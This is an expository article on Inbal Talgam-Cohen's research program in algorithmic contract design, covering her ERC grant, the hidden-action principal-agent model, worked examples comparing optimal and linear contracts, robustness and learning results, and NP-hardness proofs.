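# Inbal Talgam-Cohen's research program in algorithmic contract design

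## The aims of the program, its European grant and the model it studies

Algorithmic contract design, a field between computer science and economics, is the study of how to compute payment schemes for delegated work. A principal delegates a task to an agent, who does the work and bears its cost, while the principal collects the reward. The principal cannot see the agent's effort, only the result, which depends partly on luck. A contract sets the agent's payment for each result the principal might observe. Researchers study how to find a good contract with an algorithm, how long the computation takes, and how much the principal loses by settling for a simple contract. Inbal Talgam-Cohen, a computer scientist at Tel Aviv University, has worked on these questions since at least 2018, with Paul Dütting, Tim Roughgarden, Michal Feldman and others.

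### From truthful reports to effort

Economists have long studied contracts, and Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström won the 2016 Nobel Prize in economics for their contributions. Computer scientists mostly left the subject alone. Algorithmic game theory, the field where computer science meets economics, studies algorithms that have to work among self-interested people. One of its founding papers, by Noam Nisan and Amir Ronen in 2001, drew on a different branch of economics, mechanism design. A mechanism is a set of rules, such as an auction, under which participants do best by reporting truthfully what they want or know. In the talk abstract *Algorithmic contract theory*, Talgam-Cohen (2022) contrasted mechanisms, which secure honest input to an algorithm, with contracts, which concern whether the people who must carry out its output have any reason to do so.

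The difference matters because honest information does not guarantee effort. A platform may know every freelancer's skills exactly, match each to the right job, and still get poor results if the freelancers slack once hired. In *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists*, Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe a brand that hires a social media influencer and has to choose between a flat fee, a payment per view and a payment per sale. Another of their examples involves no money. Students put effort into whatever raises their marks, and loan applicants into whatever raises their credit scores, so whoever designs an exam or a scoring algorithm also decides where that effort goes. In a third example, an AI agent writes marketing material, and a brand could pay for it based on the campaign's results instead of the amount of text.

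In CORDIS's *Expanding algorithmic contract theory for real world application*, an entry in the European Union's database of the research it funds, Feldman dates the field to a 2006 paper in which Moshe Babaioff, Feldman and Nisan introduced a model called combinatorial agency. In this model, one principal has many agents, each of whom either works or does not, and the hard part is deciding whom to pay, given how their efforts combine. Feldman adds that the subject became prominent only in recent years.

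That dating seems fair. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen (2018) acknowledged combinatorial agency and knew of only two other computational lines of work on contracts. One measured a contract's complexity by the number of different payments in it. The other had a principal learn good contracts by trying them out on a stream of agents. Their own paper returned to the economists' basic case of one agent and asked how far a simple contract can fall short of the best one, which nobody had studied in terms of worst-case ratios. In 2020 the same three researchers studied how to compute contracts when there are too many possible outcomes to list. Much of the later work in Talgam-Cohen's program grew out of these two papers, though the field already existed.

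### Talgam-Cohen and the ALGOCONTRACT grant

According to her website, Talgam-Cohen earned a law degree and a bachelor's degree in computer science at Tel Aviv University, a master's at the Weizmann Institute and a doctorate at Stanford, and clerked for Justice Esther Hayut of the Israeli Supreme Court. Her first professorship was at the Technion in Haifa. She later moved to Tel Aviv University but keeps a visiting post at the Technion, and her research group spans both.

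The program's main funding is an individual starting grant from the European Research Council (ERC), the EU's funder of basic research, for the project ALGOCONTRACT (grant number 101077862, call ERC-2022-STG). Starting grants go to researchers two to seven years past their doctorates. *ERC awards €636m to emerging science talent across Europe* (European Research Council, 2022) announced the round on 22 November 2022, with 408 winners from nearly 3,000 proposals. Such grants are worth up to €1.5 million over five years, according to the university alliance EuroTech Universities (2022). Talgam-Cohen was still at the Technion when she won the grant, and the EU's record now places the project in Tel Aviv. The project began on 1 January 2023, and her website lists it as running from 2023 to 2028. The grant belongs to the EU research programme Horizon Europe, although several papers from the project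 credit its predecessor, Horizon 2020.

Feldman's grant, FACT (number 101170373, call ERC-2024-COG), is a separate award on related questions. Tel Aviv University's *Triple TAU Honor* (2025) reported that it was Feldman's third ERC grant. Feldman and Talgam-Cohen often publish together, so it is easy to credit one project with the other's results.

The stated purpose of ALGOCONTRACT has shifted a little. The original proposal's applications were freelancing platforms and digital healthcare. CORDIS's *Algorithmic Contract Design*, Talgam-Cohen's progress report for the period to June 2025, opens with delegation "whether to human talent or to an AI agent", and lists incentives for AI agents alongside freelancing and classification. Talgam-Cohen has since also received a grant from the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute. The European grant has also funded work on other subjects.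 Of the seventeen publications in the project's list on CORDIS, about half concern contracts directly. The others include work on fair division, on pooling expert opinions and, with the legal scholars Oren Bar-Gill and Cass Sunstein, on the harm that algorithms can do to consumers.

### The hidden-action model

Nearly all of this research starts from one model, which economists worked out in the 1970s and 1980s. The agent has n possible actions. Action i costs the agent cᵢ, which may be time, money or trouble, and one action costs nothing, so the agent can always decline to make an effort. There are m possible outcomes, and outcome j brings the principal a reward rⱼ. An action does not settle the outcome but only sets the odds: under action i, outcome j occurs with probability qᵢⱼ. The expected reward of action i is therefore

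Rᵢ = qᵢ₁r₁ + qᵢ₂r₂ + … + qᵢₘrₘ.

The principal knows all of these numbers, which is a strong assumption. What it does not know is which action the agent took. A middling sales figure may come from a lazy month or from a hard month with bad luck, so the principal can attach payments only to outcomes. A contract is then a list of payments t₁, …, tₘ, one for each outcome, and the agent who takes action i can expect to receive

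Tᵢ = qᵢ₁t₁ + qᵢ₂t₂ + … + qᵢₘtₘ.

The principal first announces the contract. The agent then chooses an action, chance determines the outcome, and the principal collects the reward and pays what the contract prescribes. Both sides are risk neutral, meaning that they care only about their average payoff. The agent's expected utility is Tᵢ − cᵢ and the principal's is Rᵢ − Tᵢ. The payment cancels out when these are added, leaving Rᵢ − cᵢ, the welfare of the action. The contract influences which action the agent chooses, and therefore how much welfare there is, and it also divides that welfare between the two parties.

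Without a suitable contract, the agent has an incentive to save effort, because the effort is hidden and someone else gets the reward. Economists call this moral hazard. Dütting and colleagues give the example of car owners who may stop caring where they park because their insurer bears all the losses. An action is incentive compatible (IC) under a contract if no other action is better for the agent, and the model assumes that the agent picks such an action.

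Two further conventions affect the answers. The first is limited liability, which requires every payment tⱼ to be zero or more, so the agent never pays the principal. If payments could be negative, the principal could sell the project to the agent for slightly less than the greatest welfare any action can produce. The agent would then own the reward and choose the action that maximizes welfare, and the principal would receive nearly all of that welfare. This solves the problem mathematically, but in practice agents such as salespeople do not usually buy the project from their employer.

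The second convention is that an agent who is indifferent between several actions takes the one the principal prefers. This seems generous to the principal, and it matters in the examples below, where the optimal contract leaves the agent exactly indifferent. The usual defence is that a tiny change in the payments would make the agent strictly prefer the intended action, at almost no cost to the principal.

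### One linear program per action

The optimal contract is the one that gives the principal the highest expected reward net of payment. Finding it looks awkward, because any change in the payments can make the agent jump to another action. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart dealt with this in 1983 by fixing the action first. Suppose the principal wants action i. The cheapest contract that gets it is the solution of this problem:

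minimise Tᵢ, subject to Tᵢ − cᵢ ≥ Tₖ − cₖ for every other action k, and tⱼ ≥ 0 for every outcome j.

The problem is a linear program because every expression in it is a sum of the unknown payments multiplied by known numbers. Computers solve linear programs quickly, even large ones. The principal solves one for each of the n actions, subtracts the minimum payment from that action's expected reward, and chooses the action with the largest difference.

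For some actions the program has no solution, because no contract can induce them. Benjamin Hermalin and Michael Katz showed in 1991 that this happens exactly when some random mixture of the other actions produces the same odds over outcomes at a lower average cost. Such a mixture rules out the action because, under any contract, it earns the agent the same expected payment at a lower average cost, so at least one action in the mixture is a better choice for the agent.

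Dütting and colleagues work through a small example with three actions and three outcomes. The last two columns follow from the others.

| | Reward 0 | Reward 1 | Reward 7 | Cost | Expected reward | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 1/6 | 5/6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |

Action 1 amounts to doing nothing, so it needs no payment and earns nothing. To get action 2, the principal only has to cover its cost of 1, for example by paying 1 whenever the reward is not zero. This leaves the principal 4 − 1 = 3.

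Action 3 is harder to buy. Covering its cost is not enough, because an agent who takes action 2 instead still has an even chance of the top outcome and saves 1 in effort. Write t₂ for the payment at reward 1 and t₃ for the payment at reward 7. The agent prefers action 3 to action 2 when

t₂/6 + 5t₃/6 − 2 ≥ t₂/2 + t₃/2 − 1,

which simplifies to t₃ − t₂ ≥ 3. What counts is the gap between the two payments, so the cheapest choice is to pay nothing for the middle outcome and 3 for the top one. The expected payment is then 5/6 of 3, or 2.5, and the principal keeps 6 − 2.5 = 3.5. That beats the 3 from action 2, so the optimal contract pays (0, 0, 3).

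If the principal also pays 1 for the middle outcome, the contract becomes (0, 1, 3). The agent then gets 1 from action 2 and only 2/3 from action 3, so it switches to action 2, and the principal's utility falls from 3.5 to 2. The middle outcome is three times as likely under action 2 as under action 3, so paying for it mostly rewards action 2.

The optimal contract leaves the agent with 0.5, the difference between the welfare of 4 and the principal's 3.5. The agent keeps this amount only because of limited liability. Without it, the principal could charge the agent 0.5 at the middle outcome and pay 2.5 at the top one. Action 3 would still be incentive compatible, but the agent would be left with nothing on average and the principal would keep all 4.

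### Why optimal contracts look strange

A contract that pays only for the best outcome is easy to explain, but with more actions and outcomes, the linear programs can produce unintuitive payments. In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues give an example with four actions and six outcomes. The bottom row shows the optimal payments, rounded.

| Reward | 1 | 1.1 | 4.9 | 5 | 5.1 | 5.2 | Cost |
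|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Action 2 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0 | 2 |
| Action 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 2.2 |
| Payment | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 3.93 | 2.04 | 0 | |

The payment rises to 3.93 at a reward of 5, falls to 2.04 at 5.1, and is zero at 5.2, the best outcome. This is because the principal wants the agent to take action 3 rather than action 4, which costs the agent another 0.2 and raises the expected reward by only 0.1. A reward of 5.2 never occurs under action 3, so paying for it could only encourage the agent to take action 4. A reward of 5.1 is good evidence against action 2, which never produces it, but it is more likely under action 4 than under action 3, so the contract pays less for it than for a reward of 5. The payments leave the agent indifferent between all four actions,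 with an expected utility of about 0.04 from each.

This contract would be hard to defend between real people, because a salesperson who had brought in 5.1 could cancel an order worth 0.1 and collect 3.93 instead of 2.04. The model assumes that the salesperson cannot change the outcome that chance delivers, but an employer would have to account for such tampering.

Optimal contracts are also fragile. In the three-action example, suppose that action 3 really costs the agent 2.01 instead of 2. Under the payments (0, 0, 3), the agent now slightly prefers action 2, so an error of half a percent in one number reduces the principal's utility from 3.5 to 2.5. A somewhat larger payment for the top outcome would have guarded against this, but the linear program includes no such margin because it treats every probability and cost as exact.

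### The five difficulties in the proposal

CORDIS's *From algorithmic game theory and mechanism design to algorithmic contract design*, the EU's entry for ALGOCONTRACT, lists five difficulties that the project was to tackle. The first is that the optimal contract is hard to compute when the agent has many possible actions. Solving one linear program per action works for a few hundred actions, but an agent who can choose any subset of twenty tasks has more than a million, and each program has a constraint for every alternative action.

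The second item on the list is that optimal contracts are unintuitive and brittle. Economists had long known this and had mostly responded by arguing that simple contracts hold up well when the principal knows little. Computer scientists added a way to measure how much worse simple contracts perform than optimal ones.

Third, a single contract works poorly for a varied population. If some freelancers need twice as long as others for the same job, a payment just high enough for the slow ones overpays the quick ones, while a payment set for the quick ones drives the slow ones away. The solution in the proposal was to personalise contracts, so the principal must either find out which kind of agent it faces or manage without knowing.

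The fourth difficulty is that contracts can undermine each other. When two clients share a freelancer and each pays for its own results, one client's higher rates may only draw effort away from the other. Economists call a setting with several principals and one agent common agency, and Tal Alon, Talgam-Cohen, Ron Lavi and Elisheva Shamash have published on it under the grant.

Last, the traditional contract format may be too weak. A list of payments for outcomes can do little to influence the agent's action when the outcomes reveal little about it. One remedy is to change what the principal observes. Yakov Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen, Haifeng Xu and Konstantin Zabarnyi studied a version of the model in which a monitoring scheme gives the principal some information about the agent's effort, and the design problem includes choosing that scheme to raise welfare.

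## How much a simple percentage contract loses, and when it is the safest choice

In practice, firms usually pay a commission rather than a list of payments that rises and falls irregularly as the result improves. Under this kind of contract, called a linear contract, the agent receives a fixed fraction α of the principal's reward, so a single number determines every payment, and a better outcome never pays less than a worse one. But the principal can no longer concentrate payment on the outcomes that are the best evidence of effort. Much of Talgam-Cohen's early work on contracts studies how much the principal loses as a result and when the loss is worth accepting.

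### How the agent responds to a percentage

Under a linear contract, action i gives the agent an expected utility of αRᵢ − cᵢ and leaves the principal (1 − α)Rᵢ. The agent's utility from each action, as a function of α, is a straight line with intercept −cᵢ and slope Rᵢ. The agent chooses the action whose line is highest at the offered α.

In the three-action example, the expected rewards are 0, 4 and 6 and the costs are 0, 1 and 2, so the agent's expected payoffs are 0, 4α − 1 and 6α − 2. The agent does nothing when α is below 1/4, takes action 2 when α is between 1/4 and 1/2, and takes action 3 from 1/2 onwards. Within each range the principal prefers the smallest α, because a larger one pays the agent more without changing the action. The best choice is therefore either α = 1/4, where the principal keeps three quarters of 4, or α = 1/2, where it keeps half of 6. Both give the principal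 3, compared with 3.5 under the optimal contract, so the percentage contract loses a seventh of the optimal profit.

The same picture works for any number of actions. The highest of several straight lines can only get steeper as α grows, so a larger fraction moves the agent to actions with a higher expected reward and a higher cost. Welfare rises along the way too, and at α = 1, where the agent keeps everything, the agent picks the action with the greatest welfare. To find the best linear contract, the principal only has to check the points where the agent switches. The switch from one action on the upper edge to the next comes at

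α = (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁)/(Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁).

Some actions are not the agent's best choice at any percentage. For example, if three actions have expected rewards of 1, 3 and 6 and costs of 0, 1 and 2, the agent switches directly from the first to the third when its share of the reward, α, reaches 2/5.

These formulas depend only on costs and expected rewards. An action's probability distribution over outcomes does not otherwise affect a linear contract, though it can greatly affect an optimal one.

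### The worst-case loss

In *Simple versus Optimal Contracts*, Dütting and colleagues proved that with n actions, the optimal contract earns the principal at most n times as much as the best linear one. At each switching point, the agent is indifferent between two actions, so the principal collects all the extra welfare that the better action creates. That extra welfare is at most what the principal earns at that point, which is at most what the best linear contract earns. The maximum welfare is the sum of at most n such steps, so it is at most n times what the best linear contract earns. No contract can earn the principal more than the maximum welfare, so the bound also applies to the optimal contract.

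They also showed that nobody can improve this bound, using a family of examples in which each action leads with certainty to its own outcome. With three actions, one member of the family looks like this:

| | Reward | Cost | Welfare | Smallest α that gets it | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Action 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Action 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |

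Every linear contract yields the principal at most 1. The optimal contract pays 97.2 for a reward of 100 and nothing for the smaller rewards, which just covers the agent's cost and leaves the principal 2.8. A linear contract with a fraction of 0.972 would also cover that cost, but it would pay the agent for the smaller rewards too. At that fraction, the agent earns 9.72 − 8.1 = 1.62 from action 2 and nothing from action 3. The principal has to raise the fraction to 0.99 before action 3 earns the agent as much as action 2, and this gives the agent 1.8 of the 2.8. With rewards of 1, 100 and 10,000 and costs chosen in the same way, the ratio of the optimal payoff to the best linear payoff rises from 2.8 to 2.98, and it approaches 3 as the rewards move further apart.

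A bound of n is little use when the agent can choose among a million combinations of tasks, so Dütting and colleagues derived two bounds that don't depend on the number of actions. If the highest expected reward is H times the lowest, the worst-case ratio is of order log H, and if the highest cost is C times the lowest, it is of order log C. The proof of the reward bound groups actions whose expected rewards are within a factor of two of each other. Using one action to represent each group loses at most a factor of two, so the bound depends on the number of groups instead of the number of actions. A thousandfold range of rewards makes ten groups, which gives a ratio of at most 20. Both bounds are also tight, up to constant factors.

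Fixing the number of outcomes does not limit the ratio in the same way. *Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) observes that some linear contract is optimal when a project either succeeds or fails and failure is worth nothing. With three outcomes, however, the ratio has no limit. Suppose the three actions in the table now produce 100 with probability 1%, 10% and 99%. Otherwise, actions 1 and 2 produce 0 and action 3 produces 101. The expected rewards are almost unchanged, so linear contracts still yield about 1. But a reward of 101 proves that the agent took action 3, so the principal can pay 9,720 for that outcome and nothing otherwise, which costs 97.2 on average. The same construction works with any number of actions, and the ratio grows with that number.

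Few agents would accept such a contract as a wage, because it pays like a lottery ticket. But Dütting and colleagues showed that even the best monotone contract, one that never pays less for a better outcome, can fall short of the optimum by a factor close to n − 1. In the worst case, a principal who insists on monotone payments therefore gains almost nothing by replacing a flat commission with bonuses or thresholds.

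The bad examples need many actions and huge ranges of both rewards and costs, and Dütting and colleagues argue that few if any popular versions of the model have all three. In the table, the best project also earns less than 3% on its cost. Still, the guarantee is weak by itself. With five actions, it ensures only a fifth of the optimum, and it doesn't indicate the typical loss, which may be closer to the one-seventh lost in the three-action example. The guarantee is mainly useful for identifying what the loss depends on.

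### When the principal knows only averages

A principal may know from past accounts what each level of effort brings in on average, but not how results vary around the average. Dütting and colleagues considered a principal who knows every cost, every possible reward and every expected reward Rᵢ, but none of the probabilities. They judged a contract by the least it could earn the principal under any probabilities that fit the known averages. They proved that the best linear contract is max-min optimal, meaning that no other contract with limited liability has a higher guaranteed minimum.

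The core of the proof is one unfavourable case. Let the lowest reward be 0 and the highest rₘ, and suppose that every action leads only to these two extremes. To match its known average, action i must produce the top reward with probability Rᵢ/rₘ. Whatever contract the principal has chosen, the agent then expects a payment of

Tᵢ = t₁ + (tₘ − t₁)Rᵢ/rₘ.

With no payments for intermediate outcomes left in the formula, the agent's expected pay is a flat fee t₁ plus a fixed fraction of the expected reward. The agent gets the fee under every action, so removing it doesn't change the agent's choice. The principal does at least as well without it, and the resulting contract is linear. (If t₁ is larger than tₘ, the fraction is negative, and the principal does better to pay nothing.) In this case, some linear contract therefore earns at least as much as the original one. That linear contract earns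 the same in every other case, because its expected payments depend only on average rewards, so its worst case is at least as good as the original contract's.

In the three-action example, the optimal payments (0, 0, 3) earn the principal 3.5 if the principal has the probabilities right. If action 2 really produces the reward of 7 with probability 4/7 and action 3 with probability 6/7, and both otherwise produce nothing, their average rewards are still 4 and 6. But the agent now prefers action 2, and the principal's utility falls to about 2.29, while the best linear contract still earns 3.

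Dütting, Ezra and colleagues proved a similar theorem for an agent who can take any set of actions at once. *Distributional Robustness of Linear Contracts* (2026) extends the approach to multitasking, to several principals who share an agent, and to teams.

The economist Gabriel Carroll had reached a similar conclusion in 2015 from a different kind of ignorance. Carroll's principal knows some of the agent's actions completely, both costs and probabilities, but the agent may have any number of other actions that the principal has never thought of. A linear contract is max-min optimal here too. A known action with expected reward R and cost c gives the agent αR − c, so the agent will switch to an unknown one only if it pays at least that much. Since the payment is a fraction α of the reward, the unknown action must bring in at least R − c/α, and the principal keeps at least

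(1 − α)(R − c/α).

Under a percentage contract, the agent cannot do well unless the principal also gets something. In the three-action example, a contract with α ≈ 0.58 guarantees the principal about 1.07, while the payments (0, 0, 3) guarantee only about 0.67. Both are far below the 3 that a principal can secure when it knows every action and its average.

Dütting and colleagues consider their own assumptions easier to interpret than the assumption that some actions are fully known and others wholly unknown. But it is also rather strange to know every average exactly and nothing else about the odds. It seems more significant that two such different kinds of ignorance lead to the same kind of contract.

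### Is the worst case the right test?

Both theorems concern the worst case, and a principal with no reason to expect it may give up profit for protection it does not need. In the three-action example, the principal gives up 0.5 of a possible 3.5.

Even by the worst-case standard, a single fixed percentage is not always the best choice. Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that in Carroll's setting the principal can improve its guarantee by drawing the percentage at random, whenever some optimal linear contract pays the agent anything. This can help because the set of hidden actions that does the most damage at one percentage may not do the most damage at another. *Optimal Robust Contract Design* (2024) and *Randomization and the Robustness of Linear Contracts* (Kambhampati, Peng and colleagues, 2025) showed that the best random scheme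 in this setting still consists of linear contracts. The second paper also proves that the gain from randomizing can be arbitrarily large.

Randomizing over contracts does not help a principal who knows each action's average reward but not the probabilities of the individual rewards. If only the lowest and highest rewards can occur, no contract beats the best linear one, so no random mixture of contracts does either.

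### When the agent's cost is private

Economists more often assume that the principal assigns probabilities to whatever it does not know and wants the best average result. Linear contracts need not be optimal under this Bayesian approach. In *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (2023), Alon, Dütting, Li and Talgam-Cohen asked when such contracts are nearly optimal.

In their model, action i takes γᵢ units of effort and each unit costs the agent c, so the action costs γᵢc. The agent's type is c, which is lower for more skilled agents. The principal knows only the distribution of c. Doing nothing takes no effort and earns nothing.

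Under a linear contract, the agent's utility αRᵢ − γᵢc equals α times Rᵢ − γᵢ(c/α), so an agent with unit cost c behaves like one who keeps the whole reward but has a unit cost of c/α. At α = 1/2, each agent works as hard as one with twice the cost who keeps the full reward, and the principal collects half of what the agents produce. The loss depends on where the welfare comes from. Many agents will still do worthwhile work with their costs doubled if the welfare comes from agents across a wide range of costs, but the doubling may eliminate the welfare if nearly all of it comes from the agents with the lowest costs.

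The small-tail condition makes this precise. It holds for a cost level κ and a fraction η when agents with unit costs of at least κ generate at least a fraction η of the maximum expected welfare. The "tail" is the cheap end of the distribution, and the condition limits how much of the welfare comes from there. Now pick a fraction q of agents, and let c_q be the unit cost that this fraction does not exceed. If the small-tail condition holds for κ = c_q/α, Alon and colleagues proved that the linear contract with fraction α has an approximation ratio of at most

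1/((1 − α)ηq)

relative to the maximum welfare. With α = 1/2, q = 1/4 and η = 1/2, for instance, the ratio is at most 16.

The guarantee is better for many familiar distributions. If costs start at zero and their density never increases, as with a uniform or exponential distribution, at least half of the agents below any given cost are also below half that cost. A sharper version of the theorem by Alon and colleagues uses this half in place of q. The small-tail condition holds with η = 1, because all the welfare comes from costs of zero or more, so at α = 1/2 the ratio is 1/(1/2 × 1/2) = 4. The benchmark is again welfare, which even an optimal contract may not reach. Compared with the optimal contract, the factor is 2. A linear contract is exactly optimal for a uniform distribution that starts at zero and extends far enough that the principal would not want to employ the costliest agents.

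Linear contracts can do badly even when agents' costs vary widely. Suppose the cost per unit of effort is spread uniformly between 1 and 100, and the agent can do nothing, produce a reward of 10 with 8.1 units of effort, or produce a reward of 100 with 97.2 units. If an agent's unit cost is above about 1.23, either job costs more than the reward it produces. Only about one agent in 400 can create any welfare, and these agents have nearly the same cost. This is almost the same as facing one agent whose cost the principal knows, which is the situation where linear contracts did badly. Alon and colleagues use a similar construction to show that the loss can still grow in proportion to the number of actions, however wide the range of costs. This is why their condition refers to the welfare that agents create as well as to the spread of their costs.

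A little uncertainty about the agent's cost also gives only a weak guarantee. If the agent's unit cost is 1 with probability 90% and otherwise uniform between 0 and 2, their bound on the ratio is 76. Alon and colleagues proved separately that, for any distribution of costs in this model, the optimal contract never beats the best linear one by more than a factor of n, the number of actions. The bound of 76 is therefore an improvement only when the agent has more than 76 actions. The case for commissions rests on the result for agents whose costs vary widely, where the bound is a small constant however many actions there are.

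Optimal contracts have further drawbacks in this setting. The principal may need to offer a menu with arbitrarily many different payment lists, even when only a few outcomes are possible. The principal can also earn less from a population of agents with lower costs.

These results all depend on agents differing in only one number. Two other 2021 papers, which Alon and colleagues discuss, study richer private information and reach more negative conclusions. Matteo Castiglioni, Alberto Marchesi and Nicola Gatti let both the costs and the probabilities of outcomes be private. The loss from linear contracts can then grow at least in proportion to the number of types, even if each agent has only two actions. Guru Guruganesh, Jon Schneider and Joshua Wang made only the probabilities private, with the same costs for all types. They found that the gap between linear contracts and the maximum welfare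 grows in proportion to the number of actions and with the logarithm of the number of types.

Suppose an agent is one of three equally likely types, and each type can either do nothing or complete one project of its own. The projects bring in 10, 100 and 1,000, at costs of 9, 99 and 999. With a general contract, the principal pays exactly the cost of each project and earns 1 from every type. With a linear contract that pays 99.9%, all three projects get done, but the principal keeps only 0.01, 0.1 and 1 from them, an average of 0.37. Lower percentages do no better, because they don't cover the costs of the larger projects. When agents differ in what they can produce, differences between types can therefore cause the same problem for linear contracts as differences between actions did earlier.

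### Learning the right percentage

A principal that deals with many agents may not need to know any of these numbers in advance, because it can try contracts and observe the results. *The Sample Complexity of Online Contract Design* (Zhu, Bates and colleagues, 2022) studies how fast it can learn. In each of T rounds, the principal posts a contract, an agent responds, and the principal sees only the outcome. Rewards and payments lie between 0 and 1. Regret is how much less the principal earns in total than the best fixed contract would have earned over the same rounds.

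Zhu and colleagues found that the lowest achievable regret over T rounds grows like T^(2/3) for linear contracts, apart from logarithmic factors. For general contracts with m outcomes, it grows at least as fast as T^(1−1/(m+2)), and their algorithm achieves about √m · T^(1−1/(2m+1)). If we ignore constants, a principal needs about a thousand rounds to bring its average regret per round down to 0.1 with linear contracts, and at least about a trillion with general contracts and ten outcomes.

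The difference comes from how little the principal loses by paying slightly too much. If the best fraction is α and the principal offers α + ε, the agent won't switch to an action with a lower expected reward, so the principal loses at most ε. The principal can therefore test fractions spaced ε apart, since one of them lies just above the best. There are about 1/ε fractions to test, and each takes about 1/ε² trials to measure accurately enough, so testing them all takes about 1/ε³ rounds, which matches the rate of T^(2/3).

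Overpaying is riskier with general contracts. In the three-action example, adding a payment of 1 for the middle outcome lowered the principal's utility from 3.5 to 2. Zhu and colleagues found that overpaying is still fairly safe if all the payments move part of the way towards handing over the full reward. Each contract therefore has a narrow cone of other contracts around it that do almost as well. The number of cones needed to cover all directions grows exponentially with the number of outcomes.

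The lower bound relies on hard cases in which the number of actions is exponential in m, and the gap narrows when there are fewer actions. According to *Regret Minimization in Single-Dimensional Contract-Design with Binary Actions* (2026), later researchers achieved regret of order mⁿT^(4/5) for general contracts, which is manageable when the number of actions n is small. Dütting and colleagues note in their introduction for computer scientists that others have avoided the exponential bound by assuming more regular probabilities.

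The regret in the two rates is also measured against different targets. A principal who learns a linear contract quickly approaches what the best linear contract earns, which is 3 in the three-action example. A principal who searches among all contracts learns more slowly but approaches 3.5, and so earns more in total after enough rounds.

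## When good contracts can be computed

A principal who only considers paying the agent a percentage of the reward has few percentages to check. Finding the optimal contract of any form takes one linear program per action, which works well unless there are too many outcomes to list. An agent who may sell any subset of 50 products can produce 2⁵⁰ outcomes. Even if the agent has only three actions, each program then has two constraints but about 10¹⁵ payments to set.

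In *The Complexity of Contracts* (2020), Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen asked what a computer can still achieve here. In their model, the principal's reward is the sum of fixed rewards for the products sold. The agent's action determines each product's probability of selling, and given that action, the products sell independently of one another. A few hundred numbers therefore describe the whole problem. The same model fits a firm that pays a headhunter according to which skills a recruit turns out to have.

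### Finding the outcomes worth paying for

The optimal contract can be short, since with n actions, some optimal contract pays for at most n − 1 outcomes. But it is hard to find those few among 10¹⁵ possible outcomes.

A good contract is easy to compute when the agent has only two actions. The best evidence of effort is the outcome in which every product that effort makes more likely to sell has sold, and no other product has. With more actions, the principal needs an outcome that counts as evidence against several alternatives at once. The linear program for finding the contract has a dual, with one unknown weight for each alternative action and one constraint for each outcome. A computer can solve the dual without listing every constraint if it can quickly find one that a proposed set of weights violates, a task called the separation problem. For contracts, this means mixing the alternative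 actions in the proposed proportions and finding the outcome that is least likely under the mixture relative to its likelihood under the intended action.

Mixing actions removes the independence between products that made the two-action case easy. If one action sells every product and another sells none, each product sells half the time under an even mixture, but the products always sell together or not at all. An algorithm can therefore no longer handle each product separately.

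Dütting and colleagues proved that finding the optimal contract is NP-hard with only three actions. Their proof uses the problem of splitting a list of whole numbers into two groups with equal products. In an example with four goods labelled 3, 4, 6 and 8, the good labelled a sells with probability 1/(a + 1) under one costless action and a/(a + 1) under another. A costly third action always sells the first good and sells each of the others half the time.

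Under the first costless action, the chance that exactly a given set of goods sells is proportional to the product of the unsold goods' labels, and under the other it is proportional to the product of the sold goods' labels. These two products always multiply to 576, so their sum is smallest when both equal 24. This happens when only the goods labelled 3 and 8 sell, and paying only for this outcome is the cheapest way to get the agent to take the costly action. With 50 goods, anyone who could compute the optimal contract could also tell whether the labels split into two groups with equal products, which is an NP-hard problem.

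### Relaxing the agent's incentives

The researchers then relaxed the requirement that the intended action be the agent's best choice. They scaled the problem so that no action has an expected reward above 1, and called a contract δ-IC if the agent could gain at most δ by choosing a different action. For any fixed number of actions, they gave an algorithm that finds a δ-IC contract at least as good for the principal as the best IC contract. Its running time is polynomial in the number of products and in 1/δ.

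The algorithm solves the separation problem approximately by taking the products one at a time. After each product, it groups partial outcomes that have nearly the same probability under every action and keeps one from each group. The number of groups grows exponentially with the number of actions but not with the number of products, so the method is efficient only when there are few actions.

An approximate answer to a separation problem usually leads to an approximately optimal solution after rescaling. Rescaling does not work for these constraints, so the researchers made the dual's constraints slightly stricter instead. In effect, this designs the contract as if the agent valued its pay for the intended action at 1 + δ times the true amount. The resulting contract costs the principal no more than the best incentive-compatible one, but a fully rational agent might choose a different action.

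### Many actions

Dütting and colleagues proved that if the number of actions can grow too, it is NP-hard to come within any constant factor of the optimal IC contract. They started from MAX-3SAT, a problem about logical formulas made of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Johan Håstad had shown that it is NP-hard to distinguish formulas whose clauses can all hold at once from formulas in which no assignment of true and false satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses.

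In their construction, each variable becomes a worthless product, and selling it stands for "true". Each clause becomes a costless action whose sales always violate that clause. The principal has one valuable product, worth 10, which sells with probability 10% under each costless action. One more action costs the agent 8.1. It always sells the valuable product and sells each worthless product half the time. The costly action has a welfare of 1.9, and each of the others has a welfare of 1.

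If some assignment satisfies every clause, the matching set of sales never occurs without effort. The principal can then offer a payment only for selling exactly that set along with the valuable product, which covers the agent's cost of 8.1 on average and leaves the principal 1.9. If no assignment satisfies much more than 7/8 of the clauses, every set of worthless products is almost as likely under an even mixture of the costless actions as under the costly one. Only the sale of the valuable product is then strong evidence of effort. The principal has to pay about 9 for that sale, because the agent must expect at least as much from working (9 − 8.1 = 0.9) as from not working (10% of 9, also 0.9). This leaves the principal about 1.

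An algorithm that always came close to the optimum could therefore distinguish the two kinds of formula. The factor is about 1.9 here, but adding more levels of effort raises it beyond any constant, much as in the examples where linear contracts perform poorly.

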